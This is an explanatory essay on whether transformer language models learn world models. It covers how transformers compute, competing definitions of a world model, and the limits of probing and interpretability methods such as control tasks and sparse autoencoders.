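# Do transformer language models learn world models and reasoning without built-in symbols?

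## What is in dispute, and what does a transformer contain?

A language model is a neural network that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Most use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, to improve the network's predictions of text. Nobody writes grammar, facts or rules of inference into the network. Trained models write programs, translate and solve mathematics problems, and researchers disagree about what inside them makes this possible.

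One camp holds that the networks have absorbed only regularities of the text. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the suspicion of "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that contains no model of the process behind the sequences. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors gave the camp its slogan, "stochastic parrot", in 2021. They defined a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by their probabilities, with no reference to meaning. The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes and criticises this definition. Bender (2023) said in a hospital lecture that the models only mimic language use.

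The opposing camp argues that learning to predict text well may involve learning about the world the text describes. Someone who knows where the pieces stand will predict the next move in a chess transcript better than someone who knows only which moves tend to follow which, so training a model to predict moves might also teach it to track the pieces. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes a general version of this claim from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that predicts it well learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. Mitchell also reports a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether some model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense.

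The training objective cannot settle what a transformer has learned. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. This inference treats what a system was trained to do as a full account of what it does. The opposite mistake is to conclude that training must have produced an internal model because one would help prediction.

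The more sophisticated scepticism, as Millière and Buckner call it, holds that transformer language models do well on inputs close to their training examples and become unreliable on inputs unlike them, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Serious sceptics do not claim that the models look up stored answers. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

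### From a prompt to a prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words or fragments of words. The 2017 model by Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. A learned table gives each token an embedding, a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers. The 2017 model had stacks of six layers and 512 numbers per token position. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

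Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed the picture of this process that most later work uses. Each token position carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward (the latter also goes by the name MLP, for multilayer perceptron), and each block reads the stream, computes something and adds its result back:

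stream after attention = stream + attention output

stream after layer = stream after attention + feed-forward output

Each block's output remains available to later blocks unless one of them cancels it. A single run from input to prediction is called a forward pass, and the lists of numbers computed along the way are called activations.

A toy case makes this concrete. Take the prompt "Rome is in" and a network with three numbers per position, one layer, one attention head and two neurons. The values below are invented, and the toy omits the rescaling that real transformers apply around each block. Let the embeddings, which already include a signal for each token's place in the sequence, be

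- Rome: (2, 0, 2)
- is: (0, 1, −1)
- in: (0, 3, 1)

The network predicts the next token from the last position, the one for "in". The attention head acts first, comparing the vector at "in" with the vectors at that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose the weights are ½ for "Rome" and ¼ each for "is" and "in". The head then takes the weighted sum of the three vectors, which is (1, 1, 1), and adds it to the stream at "in", giving (1, 4, 2). A real head also multiplies what it copies by a learned matrix, which this example omits. Some information from "Rome" has now reached the last position. Elhage and colleagues describe moving information between positions as the fundamental action of an attention head.

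The feed-forward block processes one position at a time. Neuron A adds the first two numbers of the stream and subtracts 3, which gives 2. Neuron B subtracts the third number from the first, which gives −1, but this kind of neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its output is 0. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's output. If neuron A's vector is (1, −1, 0), the block adds (2, −2, 0) and the stream becomes (3, 2, 2). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar interpretation of real feed-forward blocks, in which the incoming weights detect patterns and the outgoing weights store the content that is added when a pattern is detected.

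Last comes the score for each candidate token, its logit. Every token in the vocabulary has its own column of weights, and the logit is the weighted sum of the final stream under that column. Let the columns be (1, 0, 1) for "Italy", (1, 1, −1) for "France" and (1, 0, −1) for "bread". Because every block only ever added to the stream, each logit splits exactly into the contributions of the parts, a decomposition that Ferrando and colleagues set out for the general case:

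| Written to the stream by | Vector | Italy | France | bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "in" | (0, 3, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Attention head | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Feed-forward block | (2, −2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total (the logit) | (3, 2, 2) | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Softmax converts the logits 5, 3 and 1 into probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. If the training text continued with "Italy", the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.867, about 0.14, and the training procedure adjusts every weight in the network slightly to lower it. This penalty is the only feedback, and it depends only on the final probability, regardless of how the network produced its intermediate values.

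In this toy network, the embedding of "in" alone puts "France" ahead of "Italy". The head's contribution brings both scores to 3, and neuron A breaks the tie in favor of "Italy". Whatever the network "knows" about Rome is therefore spread over an embedding, some attention weights, a neuron and a column of output weights, and only the input and output tokens are labeled. Full-size transformers also lack labels on their internal parts. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives essentially complete pseudocode in about 50 lines, and the same pseudocode works equally well for a model of English prose or of board-game moves. The two models differ only in their training data and the resulting weights.

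### A program that stores its board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they sandwich between their own. A programmer writing a conventional Othello program would declare an array of 64 cells, each marked empty, black or white. For each move, the program fills one cell, searches outward in the eight directions and flips every enclosed line of the opponent's discs. To list the legal moves, it finds each empty cell where a new disc would enclose opposing discs in at least one direction. Li and colleagues remark that computing the board from the moves in this way is straightforward to program.

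They then trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the moves alone. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start out full). It has eight layers and uses 512 numbers to represent each position in the move sequence. All its weights, including the embeddings, start at random, so the network would have to learn even that C4 is next to B4. The code contains no array for the board and no rule for flipping discs, so any representation of the board in the trained network would have come from training, and reading the code would not reveal it.

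The old-fashioned program is a useful standard because nobody disputes what it contains. The state of each square is *present* in a cell one can print. The cells are *organised* like the board, since neighbouring squares have neighbouring indices. The program also *uses* the array, so changing one cell from white to black changes the list of legal moves, which the program computes from the array alone. A trained network can have some of these properties without the others, and much of the argument about language models arises because people offer evidence for one property as evidence for another.

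### Present, organised, used

Researchers usually test whether a network's activations contain information about a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from those activations. Millière and Buckner give the example of grammatical number. "The keys to the cabinet" must be followed by "are", because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. To test whether a model's activations contain the subject's number, researchers collect activations from many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy in that test means that the subject's number can be read from the activations.

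That finding is weaker than it may sound, because a list of Othello moves fixes the position completely. A network that only preserved the moves would already contain the board, in the sense that a complex enough probe could work it out. This is one reason for the interest in simple probes and in *linear representation*, where a property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and a weighted sum reads it off. The output columns of the toy network read the stream this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this format suits neural networks because the next layer can pick up a linearly represented property in a single step. Linear representation remains a hypothesis about trained networks, and it has exceptions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including language models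 that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

Directions also overlap. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these overlapping directions to store more properties than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network trained to compress five properties into two numbers. When the properties occurred often, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active property looks like faint activity in its neighbours, which is called interference. A direction that a probe picks out may therefore carry traces of several properties.

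To say that a model's internal states are organised is to make a claim about how they relate to one another. Even if a probe can recover the location of any city from a model's activations, the locations could be stored with no relation between them. They are organised like a map if cities that are close on the ground are close in the activations, and if moving north corresponds to roughly the same shift in the activations from any starting point. Millière and Buckner caution that such correspondences are easy to find, because among so many numbers there is nearly always some pattern that mirrors the domain. They give weight to a correspondence when the system's success depends on it.

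Testing for dependence requires an *intervention*, which means changing an activation during a forward pass and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In the toy network, setting the third number of the final stream to zero changes the logits to 3 for "Italy", 5 for "France" and 3 for "bread", so the prediction changes to "France". This proves little, because almost any change so close to the output will alter the logits. It also doesn't show what the third number represents, which might be a country or just the word "Italy". An intervention is better evidence when it is made earlier in the forward pass and has a specific result predicted in advance. For example, changing one disc on the supposed internal board should make the model predict moves that are legal on the altered board, not just different moves. For grammatical number, Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which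 erasing the number information from a model's activations made it worse at verb agreement.

A network can also use information without organising it into a model, which is what the sceptics expect to find. Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler, because rulers more often accompanied malignant lesions in its training photographs. Information about the ruler was present in the activations and the network certainly used it, but the network need not have had any model of a lesion. A shortcut like this, which gives the right answer on many inputs without solving the general problem, is called a heuristic.

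### What depends on the answer

A ruler heuristic scores well as long as the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. On familiar inputs, a network that models its domain and one that relies on shortcuts can have the same accuracy, and the difference appears only when conditions change. Mitchell also describes a network that judged whether one sentence implies another by relying on how many words the two shared. Its performance dropped sharply on sentences where word overlap didn't indicate the answer. In another of Mitchell's examples, the performance of a system skilled at the video game Breakout collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels, a change that a human player would hardly notice.

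A system that tracked paddles and balls, or lesions, should have coped with the change, because they were still there. These examples predate large language models, whose training data are so broad that far fewer inputs are unfamiliar. A very large stock of heuristics might cover most of what users ask, and companies are betting on whether that would be enough. In 2026 the newsletter Transformer reported, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and several others had left leading AI companies to build alternatives. LeCun's systems were meant to learn how the world works by observing it and acting in it. The article also found little hard evidence that making language models larger would soon stop improving them.

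## What would count as a world model?

People on both sides of that bet speak of "world models", but they often mean different things. The idea dates back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* tells this history and notes that researchers still disagree about what a world model must represent and how to detect one. Craik's model both represents the world and can simulate what would happen next, but the weakest definitions in use today require only the representation.

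### A minimal definition

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) wrote a definition of this undemanding kind for use in experiments. All three had worked on Othello-GPT and had seen heated arguments in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

The definition starts from a world, W, which can be anything that has states, such as a game board, a living room, or a person writing a review. An observation function, α, turns the state of the world into the data the network receives, and the network, f, turns those data into an output. A cut somewhere in the middle divides the network into f₁, everything before the cut, and f₂, everything after it. Z is the activations at the cut. In a transformer, Z would be the residual streams of all token positions after some layer has added its output.

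A world model, M, is a simplified description of the world, and the network contains it if some simple function g recovers it from Z. In symbols, for every state w of the world:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

On the right-hand side, φ maps the world directly to the simplified description. The left-hand side goes through the observation, the first part of the network and the readout g. In Li and colleagues' example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a living room, α is the robot's camera and M is the robot's place on a floor plan. Someone standing in the room could mark that place on the plan directly, which is what φ does. If a simple readout of the robot's activations gives the same place wherever the robot is, the network contains a floor-plan model of the room.

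Both g and φ have to be simple, or the definition is empty. Without restrictions, one could pick any g, define φ as its output, and claim to find a world model in every network. Experimenters therefore restrict g in advance to, for example, a weighted sum, the value of a single neuron or a very small network. They usually require φ to be something a person can describe and apply. This standard is loose, as Li and colleagues admit, because nobody has a formal rule for properties such as "is socially toxic", so researchers rely on human labellers.

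The equation will also rarely hold exactly in a real network. Some researchers accept a readout that is clearly better than chance. This is reasonable evidence that the network has done more than memorise surface statistics, but the network could still be using a mixture of a world model and assorted heuristics. Li and colleagues suspect that many networks are such mixtures.

### The sentiment neuron

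Their worked example is an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to predict whether a review was favourable as accurately as the best systems built for that task at the time. The parts of the definition apply to the network as follows.

| Piece of the definition | In the review network |
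|---|---|
| World, W | Reviewers, their feelings and the circumstances of writing |
| Observation, α | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| Input and output | The text so far; the next character |
| Activations, Z | The values of all the neurons at the cut |
| Readout, g | Picking out one neuron |
| World model, M | The writer's sentiment |
| Direct route, φ | A human labeller's judgement of the sentiment |

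Suppose a customer hates a blender and writes a review of it. A labeller judges the customer's sentiment to be negative. The network processes the review's characters, and the chosen neuron takes a low value. If the neuron and the labeller agree on nearly all reviews, the equation holds approximately, and the network has a world model consisting of a single number.

This may seem very little to call a world model. The example also has a gap, because labellers judge the review without access to the reviewer's mind. A neuron that matched their labels perfectly might track only the tone of the text.

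### Ruling out the trivial cases

Among other conditions, Li and colleagues count a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. In Othello, for example, this excludes a model of which squares are occupied. Apart from the four centre squares, a square holds a disc exactly when a move to it appears in the transcript, so a weighted sum over the moves already gives the occupied squares. A probe that recovered only this information would not have found anything the network had worked out. The colours of the discs are harder to read from the transcript, because later moves can flip them.

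A probe may find information in a network's activations that was already implicit in its inputs. For example, a pendulum's state consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. If a network receives only the angle, at regular intervals, a probe might still find the speed in its activations. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens implies that, for a system described by n numbers, 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the whole state. For the pendulum, five readings of the angle would be enough to recover the speed. The same problem arises for language models, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough picture of parts of the world.

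A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. This excludes networks whose task requires them to represent the information. For example, a network trained to report the sentiment of a review will contain sentiment in its late activations. The review network discussed here, by contrast, only had to produce characters. Other researchers use "emergent" to describe abilities that appear suddenly during training.

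Neither condition guarantees that the network does anything with the model. The activations might fall into two halves, with a perfect board in one half and the rest of the network reading only the other. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *causal* only when it makes a difference to the output, and they distinguish two degrees. A causally complete model determines the output entirely: for some function φ₂,

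φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z)

for all activations z, so that anyone who knows M needs to know nothing else about the activations. They think this possible in small artificial tasks, such as addition on a clock face, and do not expect it in ChatGPT.

A partial causal model determines only some aspect of the output. If h extracts that aspect, the condition becomes φ₂(g(z)) = h(f₂(z)). The sentiment neuron meets this weaker condition. When Radford's team fixed its value at zero, the network wrote reviews that human readers judged negative, and when they fixed it at one, the reviews were judged positive. The neuron alone did not determine the next character. A later study questioned how much the neuron contributes to prediction, but Li and colleagues consider that study's results unclear. Li and colleagues also require that the chosen aspect of the output varies. Otherwise one could "predict" something that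 never changes, such as the network's use of English letters, from anything.

Their last term, *local*, relaxes the definition by requiring the equations to hold only for some states of the world. For example, one language model, after additional training on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain, represented the state of that domain, but nobody had shown that the representation mattered for any other text. Calling such a world model local avoids implying that the finding applies to everything the model writes. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models may be the most that anyone can find in general-purpose systems.

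### Models one can run

These conditions don't require a network to work out what would happen next, or what would happen if someone intervened. Li and colleagues left that for future work, but other researchers consider it the main point of having a model.

*Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) compares several models of the solar system. With a little effort, a reader can use a printed map showing the sizes and distances of the planets to answer many questions, such as how much farther from the Sun Saturn is than Mercury. The map doesn't show where the planets will be next month. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can show this once someone has set it to the right starting position. But its orbits are built into its gears, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. A physical simulation that computes the forces between bodies can, but it requires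 much more computation and a much more elaborate set-up.

Being a model is then a matter of degree, which depends on what questions people can answer with it and how much of the work they must do themselves. Andreas placed the language models of 2024 between maps and orreries, and thought they moved higher on this scale when they could use tools or write out intermediate work. As an example of map-like behaviour, he noted that researchers can edit a model's activations so that it represents Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple, but its representation of Google does not change to match. He compared this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere.

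A person reads a paper map, but it is less obvious who or what reads a map inside a brain or a network. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* leaves this scientific question open. In the notation above, the reader is f₂, the later part of the network, and the experimenter's g stands in for it. Andreas's second measure is how much work the map leaves to its user, and requiring g to be simple limits that work.

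Mitchell's own definition is near the top of this scale. Mitchell describes the world models that seem important to human understanding as compressed models that can be run as simulations, capture causal structure and yield predictions. A very long list of correlations would not qualify, even if every entry were correct, because it isn't compressed. Evidence for such a model would be correct answers to questions about causes and alternatives, such as Mitchell's example of what would happen in a street scene if an approaching driver honked. Mitchell found map-like structure in language models, and something closer to an orrery in their tracking of who does what in a story, but little evidence of detailed causal simulation.

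LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, makes action part of the definition. A world model there is a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome. Research on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by acting and receiving rewards, has long used a similar formula:

next state = F(current state, action)

LeCun adds that the prediction should be in an abstract representation that omits most of the detail. Someone planning a trip from a New York office to Paris can predict that a taxi will get them to the airport without predicting every traffic light on the way. He says a world model should not be a world simulator or a video generator, so he would consider a very detailed simulation, which comes last on Andreas's scale, the wrong thing to build. He wants a system that searches through the predicted results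 of possible actions and picks the actions that achieve its goal. He says agents built on language models go straight from situation to action, with no way to predict the effect. By this definition, a network that stored an accurate Othello board and used it only to list legal moves would have at most part of a world model.

### Outputs alone, or the use of a likeness

One can also test for a world model using only the network's outputs, without probes or interventions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the world as a finite automaton, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. A model has recovered this world if, after any valid sequence, it can produce all the valid continuations and no others. Since a language model gives every token at least some tiny probability, in practice only continuations above a threshold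 count. The test works on any system that produces sequences, whatever its design.

Philosophers who study mental representation have reached nearly the opposite position. Many start from structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. The standard example is a rat's place cells, neurons that each fire in a particular location. Cells for adjacent locations tend to fire together, so their joint activity mirrors the layout of the surroundings. Because such correspondences are easy to find, as Millière and Buckner warned, the philosopher Nicholas Shea and others hold that one counts as a representation only if the system exploits it. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies this requirement to language models and cites a summary of it by Jonny Lee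 and Daniel Calder. According to that summary, the system must have a task whose outcome depends on a component that resembles the things relevant to the task, and success must depend on how close the resemblance is. Place cells would meet these conditions under some models of route planning, in which the rat finds the shortest path by running activity through the place-cell network while standing still.

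This is stricter than Li and colleagues' causal condition. If changing a language model's stored position for Lyon changes what the model writes about Lyon, the position has a causal effect, but that doesn't show that the model ever uses the *distances* between cities. Better evidence would be that distorting the layout of the stored positions produced errors that matched the distortion in size and location.

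Williams also points out that a correspondence with the world may be coincidental or a by-product of a correspondence with something else. Language models receive and produce only text, so activations that mirror geography might be useful to the model because they mirror how people write about places. The same doubt applied to the sentiment neuron. Williams thinks experiments could still show that text-only models represent things outside language, if they show that the models exploit the correspondence in a task that concerns the world.

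### A lookup table for tic-tac-toe

The definitions give different answers for a case that Li and colleagues use to justify looking inside a model. Tic-tac-toe has only 549,946 possible sequences of moves, counting the empty board and unfinished games, so a table could have a row for each one. Each row would list every legal next move, with the best one first. A program that found the right row and played the first move listed would never lose.

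The table meets the behavioural definition perfectly, because it allows every valid continuation and no others. (A table that listed only the best move would play just as well but fail the definition, because it would never produce the other legal moves.) Li and colleagues think it is unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

Their formal definition supports this verdict. Treat the table as a network with one neuron per row, which switches on when the program uses that row. A weighted sum of these neurons can recover the board, because the weights can store the board for each sequence. But then all the information about boards is in the weights of g, and a probe trained on half of the rows would do no better than chance on the other half. The "learned" condition also excludes the table, because a simple readout of the transcript already gives the board. Marks in tic-tac-toe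 never move or change sides, so odd-numbered moves are always crosses and even-numbered moves are always noughts.

The table also fails Mitchell's standard, since it spreads the game's 5,478 distinct positions over half a million rows and compresses nothing. It fails Shea's too, because corrupting one row spoils only one answer, so the program's success does not depend on any overall likeness between the table and the game. LeCun's wording gives a less clear result. A similar table that listed the board resulting from each move would predict the outcome of every action, and only his requirement of an abstract representation counts against it.

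Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that such tables are possible only for tiny games. No machine could hold a row for every possible game of Othello, so a system that got all of them right would have to compute its answers in a more compact way. This seems correct, but experimenters can check only a sample of games, and a large set of heuristics may do well on a sample.

### Would a world model be enough for understanding?

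Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, use "world model" to mean internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They argue that even a genuine world model would not settle whether machines understand anything. Much of the interest in world models comes from the hope that it would.

Their main example is a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, a computer made of spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641, and a certain domino never falls. Using a model that tracks every domino, we could explain this by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes never fell, and so on back through their neighbours. Each step is true, but a person would want the explanation that 641 is prime, and a list of which dominoes stand and which have fallen doesn't include that fact.

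Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about proofs, drawing on Henri Poincaré. Checking that each step follows is different from seeing why the steps come in that order. Many mathematicians can verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are sums of two squares but still struggle to understand it. Gupta and Pruthi also cite Karl Popper's discussion of Niels Bohr's atom. Someone might picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits but not realize that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies.

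One could answer that the world model should include primality among its states. Gupta and Pruthi reply that a framework free to add any abstraction it needs can never fail, and that the theorist would then have put the understanding in by hand. That objection is fair for abstractions added after the fact, but it has less force against a property named in advance. An experimenter could decide beforehand to look for "641 is prime" in a network's activations, change it and see whether the predicted dominoes change, and this test could fail. Gupta and Pruthi dispute the step from having a world model to understanding, but they do not claim that AI systems are unable to understand.

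Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, prefer to grade understanding by what researchers find inside a model. At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Their example is a direction in the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. When researchers amplify it, the model brings up the bridge constantly. State-of-the-world understanding links such concepts into facts. It can be static, as with "Marie Curie was a physicist", or dynamic, when the model updates its representation as a situation changes. Principled understanding requires a mechanism that captures the rule behind many facts, so the model no longer depends on memorising each one.

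A world model as Li and colleagues define it would belong mostly to the middle tier. Even the top tier falls short of what Poincaré wanted, because a network could contain a general procedure for addition without anything that corresponds to knowing why it works. Beckmann and Queloz consider these forms of understanding radically different from the human kind, partly because a model may run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel.

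### The same result, two verdicts

Two researchers could accept every measurement of the sentiment neuron and still disagree about whether the network has a world model. A researcher using Li and colleagues' definition would report a causal, though incomplete, world model, while one using LeCun's would report none, since nothing in the network predicts what an action would cause. Repeating the experiment with more reviews would not bring them closer, because they disagree about the definition.

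Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes through Manhattan. It nearly always chose legal turns but did badly when they forced it to take detours, and they concluded that it was very far from having recovered the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) accept that the model fails these tests. But inside it they found what they describe as a faithful map that the model uses to choose its turns, and they concluded that it meets the philosophers' requirements of correspondence and exploitation. The taxi model therefore fails the behavioural definition but, if their analysis is right, passes the internal ones, which is the reverse of the lookup table. Beckmann and colleagues would rather study the model's separate capacities, such as keeping track of its position, than rule on whether it has a world model.

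Andreas (2025), in *Language Models as World Models?*, says that some of the questions in this debate are terminological and that the most important ones are empirical. The taxi dispute contains both kinds. It is partly about whether to call a map a "world model" if the model sometimes loses track of its position on it, which is a matter of definition. It is also about the empirical question of whether the model has a map at all, and the evidence for that depends on the reliability of the probes and interventions that found it.

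## What does a successful probe show?

Claims that a network contains a map, a board or a grammatical category usually begin with a probe, and the commonest kind is linear. For grammatical number, it takes the activation vector h that one layer produces at the subject and predicts whether the subject is singular or plural. The model's own weights stay fixed. The probe consists of a table of weights W, with one row for each label, and a list of constants b, also one for each label. Its prediction is

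label probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

Each row of W gives the score for one label as a weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. Researchers then test the probe on sentences not used in training.

A probe accuracy of 87.8 per cent, for example, cannot be judged high or low on its own, a problem Belinkov (2021) raises in *Probing Classifiers*. The accuracy depends on the model and its training text, but also on the probe and the examples used to train it.

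### When the probe learns the task

A linear probe can fit labels that mean nothing. With two labels, coded +1 and −1, a probe for vectors of d numbers needs d weights w and one constant b such that

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every point xᵢ with label yᵢ. For d + 1 points, this is a system of d + 1 linear equations with d + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position (three points in a plane must not lie on one line, four points in space must not lie on one plane, and so on), the system has a solution for every choice of labels. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the labels −1, +1 and −1. The weights (2, 0) and the constant −1 fit them exactly, and other weights fit each of the seven other labellings. Othello-GPT has 512 numbers per position, so a linear probe could match any labels for 513 of its activation vectors, including labels from coin flips.

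Testing on new examples exposes this, because the old coin flips give no information about the new ones. But in language experiments, most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe can score well by memorising that "dog" is usually a noun, without using anything the language model computed about the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this memorising a probe can do. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over, and probed it for 45 parts of speech. For their control task they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it the same everywhere, so that "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags. A probe that gets them right must have memorised them, and Hewitt and Liang call the difference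 between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the second also learned nearly 93 per cent of a nonsensical tagging, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags and made it much more selective. A harder task is to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The probe with the large hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on this task, about three points more than a simpler probe, but it scored 93.0 per cent on the random version.

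Accuracy on a control task's random labels depends on the network as well as the probe, contrary to the reasoning behind control tasks, which assumes that it measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. A probe with hidden layers scored 69.6 per cent on the random tags with the trained network and 45.7 per cent with the random one. A linear probe scored 48.8 and 35.8 per cent. To memorise a tag for each word, a probe has to tell the words apart, and the trained network makes that easier. Low selectivity can therefore come from activations that keep words distinct as well as from an overly powerful probe.

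The two checks gave opposite results for their own method. It learns a sequence of vectors to place in front of the sentence, and GPT-2 itself then outputs the tag, without a separate classifier. Its accuracy was 94.3 per cent with GPT-2's trained weights but only 13.1 per cent with random weights, hardly better than always answering with the most common tag, so the method apparently contributes little knowledge of its own. Yet it learned 74.5 per cent of the random tags on the trained network, which gave it the lowest selectivity of the three methods.

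Control tasks also have a narrow range. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, where the danger is that the probe memorises the vocabulary, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Another approach is to penalise complex probes. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A property that a simple probe can extract needs fewer bits. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for weighing accuracy against complexity, because neither is a good measure alone. A probe that answers "noun" every time is as simple as possible, and a very flexible one can get high accuracy by learning the task. Belinkov reports that some researchers have argued for using the most powerful probe available, since it gives the best estimate of the total information present. That estimate would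 be of little use for Othello-GPT, because the moves in its input already determine the board.

### What an untrained network contains

Even a selective probe may find something that was already in the input. One way to check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang did this with a network that received ELMo's word vectors but had random weights in the layers that combine words. A linear probe on it identified 96.3 per cent of the parts of speech, compared with 97.2 per cent for ELMo's first layer and 96.6 for its second. By accuracy alone, learning to use context added less than one percentage point. The selectivities differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network, 26.0 for the first layer and 31.4 for the second, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising words in the untrained network than in ELMo's second layer.

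The gap is much larger for GPT-2 when all of the comparison network's weights are random, including those of the word vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan found that a linear probe for parts of speech scored 89.6 per cent on the trained network and 38.8 per cent on the random one. This is good evidence that training made a difference, but a random network is a weak baseline because it scrambles its input. A plain table of each word's most common part of speech would score far higher than 38.8 per cent. A probe must also beat simple readouts of the input to meet the "learned" condition in the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

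The same problem affects tools that look for properties without labels. A sparse autoencoder, the most widely used of these, rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a long learned list:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Nearly all the z's are zero for any given token. Researchers examine which texts activate a direction and often find a recognisable theme, such as legal language. The tool is meant to undo superposition.

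In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Another language model used sample texts to write an explanation of each direction the autoencoders found, then used the explanation to predict which tokens in other samples activated that direction. For the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. In a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, they worked barely better than chance.

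A random transformer still gives the same word similar activations each time it appears. "Active on this word" is then an accurate explanation, but it describes the text rather than anything the model learned in training. The standard scores missed a difference that Heap and colleagues found by measuring how many distinct tokens activated each direction. In the trained models, but not the random copies, directions became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract properties.

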